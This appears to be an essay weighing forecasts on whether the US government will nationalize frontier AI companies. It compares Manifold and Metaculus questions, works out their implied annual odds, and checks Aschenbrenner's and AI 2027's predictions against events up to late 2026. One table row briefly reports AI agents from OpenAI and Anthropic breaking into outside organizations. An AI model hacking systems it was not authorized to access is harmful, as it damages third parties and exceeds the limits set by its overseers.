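Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has the most detailed criteria of these questions. In September 2025, nine traders gave a 78 percent chance that at least one frontier company would undergo soft nationalization by January 1, 2030, and a 47 percent chance of hard nationalization. (Metaculus has a similar question with the same categories, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024). It stood at 75 and 40 percent two months later, but only two people had answered it.)

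Nothing close to hard nationalization exists. It requires the government to have either majority ownership with voting rights or enough control that most of these four conditions hold: all staff are federal employees with security clearances, the government appoints or approves the executives, it owns and classifies all the research, and it is the only legal distributor of the products.

Soft nationalization is much easier to reach. To qualify, a company has to be under direct federal oversight that meets at least one condition in two of three categories.

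| Category | Some conditions that would count | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Permanent government liaisons with broad oversight; two government board members; federal approval of executives | Not met. The White House accord calls for outside auditors and board committees, which the companies choose |
| Operations | Federal licenses for large training runs; approval of every foreign customer; approval of any sale to the government; federal cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's | Arguably met on a loose reading |
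| Finance | A special share with a veto; over 25 percent of the votes; a profit cap or compulsory profit-sharing | Not met. Officials have discussed voluntary shares with the companies |

The operations category is the weak point. For 18 days in June, Anthropic needed government approval before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which comes close to meeting the condition on foreign customers. Federal agencies also have to approve cloud software before using it, so on a literal reading, any company that sells AI to the government already meets the condition on government sales. A strict judge would reply that ordinary purchasing rules are not direct federal oversight of a developer, and that the June controls covered only two models and have ended.

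Under the soft test, the government could settle the question with one more step, such as taking a golden share in an AI developer, like the one it holds in U.S. Steel. That would count even if the developer kept full control of its training, but a passive 5 percent stake would not. Senator Sanders's bill would easily meet the soft test but might narrowly miss the hard one.

The 78 percent is therefore quite reasonable as a forecast that the criteria will be met, but it is little help in predicting whether officials will direct frontier research, and even less help in predicting mergers. Under the rules, a company that merges with another continues as the new company, so a merger alone doesn't affect whether the criteria are met.

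There is one hint in the figures for individual companies. Traders gave hard nationalization a 21 percent chance at OpenAI, 25 percent at Anthropic, 19 percent at Google DeepMind, 30 percent at xAI and 39 percent at some other frontier company. If these events were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.79 \times 0.75 \times 0.81 \times 0.70 \times 0.61 \approx 80\%.$$

The traders put it at 47 percent, which may mean they expected the government to take over either several companies or none. That would fit a national project, but with nine traders the pattern may be chance.

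### Which numbers deserve weight?

Forecasts of who will control the first powerful system are the most useful for judging whether governments can act in time. Most of the Manifold questions are only about whether something happens by a fixed date. If AIR-10 arrived in 2027 and the government seized its developer in 2029, the Manifold traders who had bet on nationalization would win, even though the forecast of a government-led AIR-10 had been wrong.

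| Forecast | Figure | People | Ownership or control? | Merger? | Before or at transformative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025: government-led project builds AIR-10 | 34% | 11 | Control | Yes, within the 14% for a consortium | Yes |
| Metaculus, late 2024: nationalized organization builds first AGI | 12% | 69 | Ownership | No | Yes |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026: government project builds first AGI | 11% | 97 | Control | Not specifically | Yes |
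| Manifold, November 2025: a government reveals human-level AGI first | 9% | 60 | Control | No | Yes |
| CoinRithm, June 2026: top US laboratory nationalized by 2030 | 65% | 39 | Ownership | No | No |
| Manifold, September 2025: soft nationalization by 2030 | 78% | 9 | Partial control | No | No |
| Manifold, September 2025: hard nationalization by 2030 | 47% | 9 | Either | No | No |
| Manifold, September 2025: major US laboratory nationalized before 2029 | 23% | 9 | Either | No | No |
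| Manifold, April 2026: public "Manhattan Project" in the US or China by 2030 | 77% | 7 | Either, or just public money | Yes, as one of several routes | No |

Different deadlines explain less of the spread than one might think. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, a probability $P$ over $T$ years implies an annual chance of

$$1 - (1-P)^{1/T}.$$

In September 2025, the 47 percent for hard nationalization by 2030 implied an annual chance of about 14 percent, while the 23 percent for nationalization before 2029 implied about 8 percent. People on the same site in the same month thus gave similar events very different annual chances. Anyone who noticed could have bet against the higher figure and for the lower one, but apparently too few people cared enough to do so.

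Traders had little reason to correct a small error in the price. A trader who put the probability of hard nationalization at 40 percent when the market price was 47 percent could bet against it and expect to gain about 13 percent, but would have to wait more than four years for the payout. That is about 3 percent a year, and traders could earn more play money on questions that close next week. Small errors can therefore last for years, although large ones are still worth correcting.

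Some of the figures are hardly forecasts. Manifold's question on the year of the first nationalization had three traders in January 2025, and its answers for each year from 2031 to 2035 and for "later or never" all stood at exactly 50 percent, which looks like a starting value that nobody had changed. The outcome depends on whether leading news networks or the government use the word "nationalization". A golden share could therefore count if headlines used the word loosely, while a takeover might not count if the government called it a "partnership".

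The workshop had better definitions, and its participants had to explain their forecasts. But its organizers looked for participants partly through their own professional networks, which may have favored people who already took rapid AI progress seriously. There is also little evidence that anyone can forecast this kind of event ten years ahead. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite only two studies in which a similar method did well over decades, and one study of how accurate the best individual forecasters are over long periods, which covered conditions that change slowly.

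The absence of a takeover so far is weak evidence about which forecasters were right. If the chance of a takeover were 10 percent a year, two years would still pass without one about four times in five.

### Two predictions with dates

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a date more openly than most forecasters. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure location, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading labs to merge "voluntarily". He did not insist on formal nationalization, and thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

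| Aschenbrenner's prediction | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frightening demonstrations of AI, perhaps of autonomous hacking | Happened. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations |
| Washington becomes somber around 2026 or 2027 | Partly. Both parties have backed safety bills, but the president opposes binding limits |
| Proof that China has infiltrated American laboratories may be the trigger | Officials suspected that a China-linked group had access to Mythos, but have published no evidence |
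| Laboratories merge and Congress provides trillions | Neither has happened |
| Core researchers work at a secure site by late 2026, 2027 or 2028 | No public sign of it |

He was right about the alarm, and roughly right about when it would come. But he expected it to lead to a single project, and in 2026 it led to export controls, voluntary promises and draft regulations. His prediction runs until the end of 2028, and people could easily disagree about whether it has come true. Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, for example, but the mission has no authority over what the developers train, so counting it would leave out nearly everything that made the prediction interesting.

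Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* has the opposite problem of excluding real projects. It requires at least 200 researchers at a secure location, a main focus on national security, and a trillion dollars spent on computing before the deadline. A project with a $200 billion budget would not count, and a secret one might not either. In December 2024, 38 traders put the chance of a qualifying project at 40 percent, although one commented that the trillion dollars was a very high bar.

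Anderson-Samways and Delaney summarized the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* as predicting a close partnership by 2027 between the US government and the leading developer, with government control over key decisions on training and deployment. In one of the scenario's two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rival projects and transfer most of their computing power to the leader. That would end the domestic race without combining the companies' staff.

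The government now has some influence over deployment, as the June directive showed, but nothing comparable over training. The companies decided on the 2026 pauses themselves, and the government is still in court with Anthropic, one of the strongest developers. Officials have a year left to form the partnership that *AI 2027* describes. Its forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so they think the technology is still roughly on the scenario's schedule, while the government is well behind it.
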